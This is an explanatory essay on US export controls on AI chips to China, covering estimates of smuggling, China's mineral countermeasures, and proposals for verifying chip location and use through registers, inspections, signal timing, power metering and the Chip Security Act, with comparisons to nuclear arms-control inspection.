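Smuggled chips account for a large share of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range doesn't depend on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

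Earlier evidence was weaker. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records are harder to dismiss. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Huang conceded at the Senate hearing that smugglers had probably diverted some of Nvidia's chips (BNN Bloomberg, *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted*, 2026).

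These figures weaken the claim that the controls have denied China advanced chips, but they do little to undermine the wider argument for slowing China down. Even with the smuggled chips, China's total is small compared with what the large American companies are installing.

### Self-reliance and lost sales

Miller argued in 2023 that China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the controls, in reply to critics who say the controls backfired by prompting it. Chinese leaders, including Xi Jinping, had called for independence from foreign chips since at least 2014 and were already spending billions of dollars a year on it. In CFR's *The War Over the World’s Most Critical Technology*, an interview from about the same time, Miller called the Chinese government "a mediocre venture capitalist" whose subsidies had produced some real successes, especially in chip design, alongside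 many failures and some outright frauds.

The chronology is right but not conclusive. Miller also said in 2023 that Chinese funding for chips did not seem to have risen after the controls. A year later Beijing set up a new state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), larger than either of the two before it. The controls also gave Huawei and SMIC large customers who had no better supplier, which subsidies could not easily have done. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies that wanted the best AI chips bought Nvidia's.

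The H200 episode supports Miller on China's intentions but suggests that his sweet spot no longer exists. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing held most of them back to protect its own producers. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have raised China's total compute by more than a fifth, so China chose part of its shortage in late 2026. In June 2026 Miller said that China had been "underspending" on AI, which points to another cause besides American rules. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because a company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to budget for data centres.

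The cost to American firms looks modest for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. IFP points out that when factories cannot keep up with worldwide demand, chips sold to China leave fewer for everyone else. Nvidia can therefore sell many of the same chips, or others made with the same capacity, to American buyers.

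Huang's objection concerns the longer term. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Miller's account of Nvidia's success lends this some support. Miller thinks Nvidia's real advantage is CUDA, the programming software that everyone in the industry already knows. Chinese developers who spend years learning Huawei's software instead may stay with it even if Nvidia is allowed back, and Huawei could then offer the same software to customers in other countries.

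### China's own choke points

China's first well-known response came in 2023, when it barred many Chinese companies from buying memory chips from Micron. Miller expected China to buy fewer foreign chips over time anyway. China's controls on mineral exports have given it much more leverage, because they threaten supplies that American companies cannot easily replace. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers use gallium in some radio and power chips, and germanium goes into fibre optics.

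Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Some go into strong magnets for electric cars, missiles and the precise motors in chipmaking machines. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. In October it added five more and, for the first time, extended its rules to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the American rules cover chips made abroad with American technology.

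The threat won concessions. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, China paused the October controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. China has since extended its pause until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension ends on the same day, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A separate pause covers gallium, germanium and other materials until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licences for the first seven rare earths remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth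 Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

China's hold on rare earths is probably easier to break than ASML's on EUV machines. Other countries have deposits and know how to refine them, and the main obstacles are cost, pollution and the years it takes to build a refinery. These alternatives give buyers little protection in the short run. A manufacturer that runs out of rare-earth magnets has to stop production, while a Chinese AI company that cannot buy new GPUs can keep using its old ones.

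Beijing called the November 2026 chip rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" in reply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Beijing's simplest step would be to let the pause on the October controls lapse in January.

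## How chips could be used to govern AI

Export controls restrict which countries can buy advanced chips. Some researchers also want to use chips to enforce rules about AI, including rules that the United States and China might agree on. Miller's case for the controls, as he put it to Noahpinion in 2023, rested on a different aim, slowing China's military.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea of governing AI through chips six weeks before the episode. AI developers use data, algorithms and compute to produce trained models. Data, algorithms and models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. A leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings that use a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect a large project. A seller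 can refuse to supply chips, and a regulator can count them and measure what they can do. So few firms make them that a government could regulate most of the supply through those firms.

The Center for Humane Technology's podcast returned to this subject in 2026 in the episode *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. The guests were Tim Fist of IFP and Janet Egan of CNAS, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with 18 others. They discussed verification, which means checking that chips are where their owner says and that the owner uses them as agreed, without relying on trust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they would support having the option of a global slowdown. An agreement might, for example, let everyone run existing models but forbid training a more powerful one. However, no company or country is likely to slow down if it suspects that a rival is secretly carrying on.

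### Counting and inspecting chips

The simplest tool is a register of every AI chip and its owner. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS keep one for exported chips and that owners report any they resold, lost or destroyed. A register records who should have each chip, but it cannot confirm that they still have it, and it leaves out chips that nobody reported. BIS had no register when CNAS wrote, and IFP was still recommending one in August 2026.

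Inspectors could then check a random sample. Fist said on the podcast that the world had about 20 million AI chips, and that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that they were all where they should be. Taken literally, this is far too few, because if only one chip were missing, inspectors would have to check 18 million to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The figure makes sense if the aim is to detect larger losses. If m of the 20 million chips are missing, the chance that 10,000 random checks fail to find any of them is about (1 − m/20,000,000)^10,000. A year of inspections would therefore have about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 4,600 were gone, and about a 39% chance if only 1,000 were gone.

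Fist's number matches the model in the CNAS paper, which was designed to detect whether 10,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster, had gone missing within any six months. The paper gives the number of inspections needed in each six-month period as ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S), where p is the confidence required, N the number of missing chips and S the total. For 20 million chips and 90% confidence, this is about 4,600 inspections every six months, or 9,200 a year. CNAS rounds the annual rate to one chip in 2,000, which gives 10,000 inspections.

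Smuggling on the recent scale would be much easier to detect. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If that many chips on a register of 20 million were missing, about 100 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Compiling the register and getting access to the chips would be harder. BIS made only about 1,000 checks on buyers of all kinds of controlled goods in 2021.

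CNAS estimated that 5,000 inspections would cost only around $12 million a year, because owners would post chips to American trade offices at short notice. But researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, told Tavenner that postal inspections were not secure enough. Visiting a site costs more but reveals more, since an inspector can count all the servers there. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months. It puts the price at $2.5 million a year per million chips, so covering 20 million chips would cost $50 million a year.

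### Locating a chip from its replies

A regulator can also check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message over the internet, the chip sends back a reply signed with its own secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can go faster. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km.

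How quickly a chip must reply to show that it is outside China depends on where the server is. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out the chip being in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 km away. A server in Bangkok would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is only about 800 km from there.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. An owner can delay replies to make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. The method depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another machine.

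CSET compared this method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. It recommends using inspections to follow up on suspicious results. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Regulators would need the data centre's customer records to tell the difference.

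Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not install it, so the dispute is over whether to make location checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

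### The Chip Security Act

These requirements come from the Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsored. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The May 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the main requirements, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

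That version allows up to a year and lets the department choose among methods, including timed signals and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it calls for only "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the point is sound, because sampling works only if owners cannot predict which chips an inspector will check.

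The bill has a good chance of becoming law. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, endorsed it and related chip bills on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders had already agreed to put three of these bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, and expected to publish the text within days (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

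Fist favours a further step, which he calls conditional export controls. BIS would license chips above a certain performance only if they had features such as location verification, and would allow chips with those features into more countries. This would give Nvidia a commercial reason to add the features. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS came close to this in early 2025, when it made one type of authorisation depend on whether the buyer could show that chips had stayed in the approved country.

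### Checking what chips are doing

An agreement to limit training would need evidence of where chips were and what they were computing. Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can take a "fingerprint" of the program running there and sign it with the chip's key. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A company could therefore publish the fingerprint of its usage log immediately and show the log to an inspector later, and the inspector could tell whether anyone had altered it since.

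A signed record proves that a certain program ran on a certain chip, but not that the chip did nothing else or that the company had no other chips. Egan explained that owners can use today's hardware to support a claim they want to make, but the hardware does not reveal the activity of owners who would rather not disclose it. IFP suggests adding spot checks, in which an automated system would rerun a small part of the recorded work and compare the results.

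Power meters could help with owners who reveal less. Training a large model runs thousands of chips in step, so power use is high, with large, coordinated peaks. Running a finished model for users tends to draw less power, and more evenly. Meters can record this difference without access to the data, and a data centre can add them to existing chips. IFP says early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial when the operator is not trying to hide anything. It is not yet known whether this would still work against an operator who disguised training as ordinary use.

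Even a reliable meter would not show which model a company was training or why. Companies also train models by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, which probably looks more like ordinary use on a meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six approaches to verification, many of which nobody has yet built or tested under pressure. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on the technology.

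### Hidden chips and lost time

All these tools work best on chips that inspectors know about, and Egan acknowledged that there is probably already a lot of untracked compute. The 450,000 smuggled chips in Tavenner's article would have filled one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Large data centres are easy to spot from space, but Egan noted that their owners have had little reason to hide them so far. A treaty would give owners a reason to hide them. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its methods.

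Tampering is another problem, since a government that wanted to cheat would possess the chips and have skilled engineers to work on them. Egan thought hardware that could withstand this was "well over a year away". Until then, inspectors could use seals and cameras, as they do at nuclear sites. Fist thought existing chip features, backed by human inspections, could support a basic system within 12 months, but that the features alone would be "extremely brittle".

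New chips would take longer. Fist said designers must settle a chip's features about a year before production starts, and that it would take at least another year for the new chips to make up most of the world's compute. The second year is plausible. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, as Epoch AI found it has since 2024, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. But Fist said many people at the leading AI companies expected that within 18 months, AI would be able to design its own successor. If they are right, an agreement would have to rely on the chips already in use.

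Better algorithms also weaken any rule based on a fixed amount of compute. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train this year would take 10,000 next year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". That seems right over several years. But the owners of the largest clusters also benefit from better algorithms, so dangerous new abilities will probably still appear there first. Rules on chips could give governments time to prepare before those abilities spread.

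Chinese-made chips are a smaller gap in chip-based oversight for now. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But Washington cannot require Huawei to add a location feature, so the gap would grow if China produced more chips. Power meters and inspections work with any make of chip, but only if Beijing allows them.

### Privacy and trust

Critics also worry about surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would cover data-centre chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, but not phones or laptops. Developers could not easily avoid the rules by linking many ordinary devices, because the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. This reply addresses the worry about personal devices better than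 the one about businesses, whose confidential work runs in the data centres that inspectors would monitor.

Foreign customers may also distrust chips that send information to an American company or government. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. The concern is realistic, since in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied.

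A deeper objection is that the same concentration that makes chips easy to regulate would give whoever controlled the system great influence over everyone else's AI. Sastry and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for guardrails against abuse. Egan's answer is to involve experts from other countries. She recalled that China once left Australian lobsters to rot in port, saying they contained traces of metal. Australia's own tests did not settle the dispute, because each side could dismiss the other's results.

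American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss the subject. Egan said that after meeting Xi in 2026, Trump had spoken of possible cooperation on AI safeguards. Fist thought both governments feared that criminals or terrorists might obtain models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In August IFP said a US-China dialogue on AI risks was planned for September and suggested using it to discuss verification methods. The American chip rule of November has since given Beijing a new grievance.

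### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Fist compared his 10,000 chip inspections with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites, according to AMC Insights (2026). The totals are only loosely comparable because an IAEA visit may cover a whole reactor or enrichment plant, while one of Fist's inspections may cover a single chip. Chip inspection might therefore be less work overall, even with three times as many checks.

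The basic method is similar. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare their nuclear material and where they keep it, and inspectors check the declared sites. In 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that their visits to declared sites had missed. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look beyond those sites. Egan takes this as evidence that an imperfect system can improve, though it also shows how much an inspected country can hide before the system does.

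Nuclear treaties offer a good model for inspections that protect secrets. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors X-rayed railway cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. The images showed a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, without exposing the rest of the design. Power meters and fingerprints are likewise meant to check AI companies' compliance without exposing their secrets.

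Egan also pointed to nuclear tests. Experts once doubted that seismic stations could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has detected all six North Korean tests. The precedent also suggests that agreement could be slow. Governments left underground tests out of the partial ban of 1963 and did not agree on a full ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.

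AI is harder to verify than uranium enrichment in one important respect. Inspectors can find enriched uranium years after production, and a country that wants more has to make more. But once a company has trained a model, it can copy the file and run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than the training took, so inspectors would need to catch a forbidden training run before it finished.

Governments would also have to decide how to respond to a violation. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage notes that the United States and Israel largely agreed on the facts but apparently disagreed over whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. He argues that an AI inspectorate would not by itself settle how governments should respond to a country that refused to follow the rules. The 1987 missile treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed, but it collapsed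 in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.
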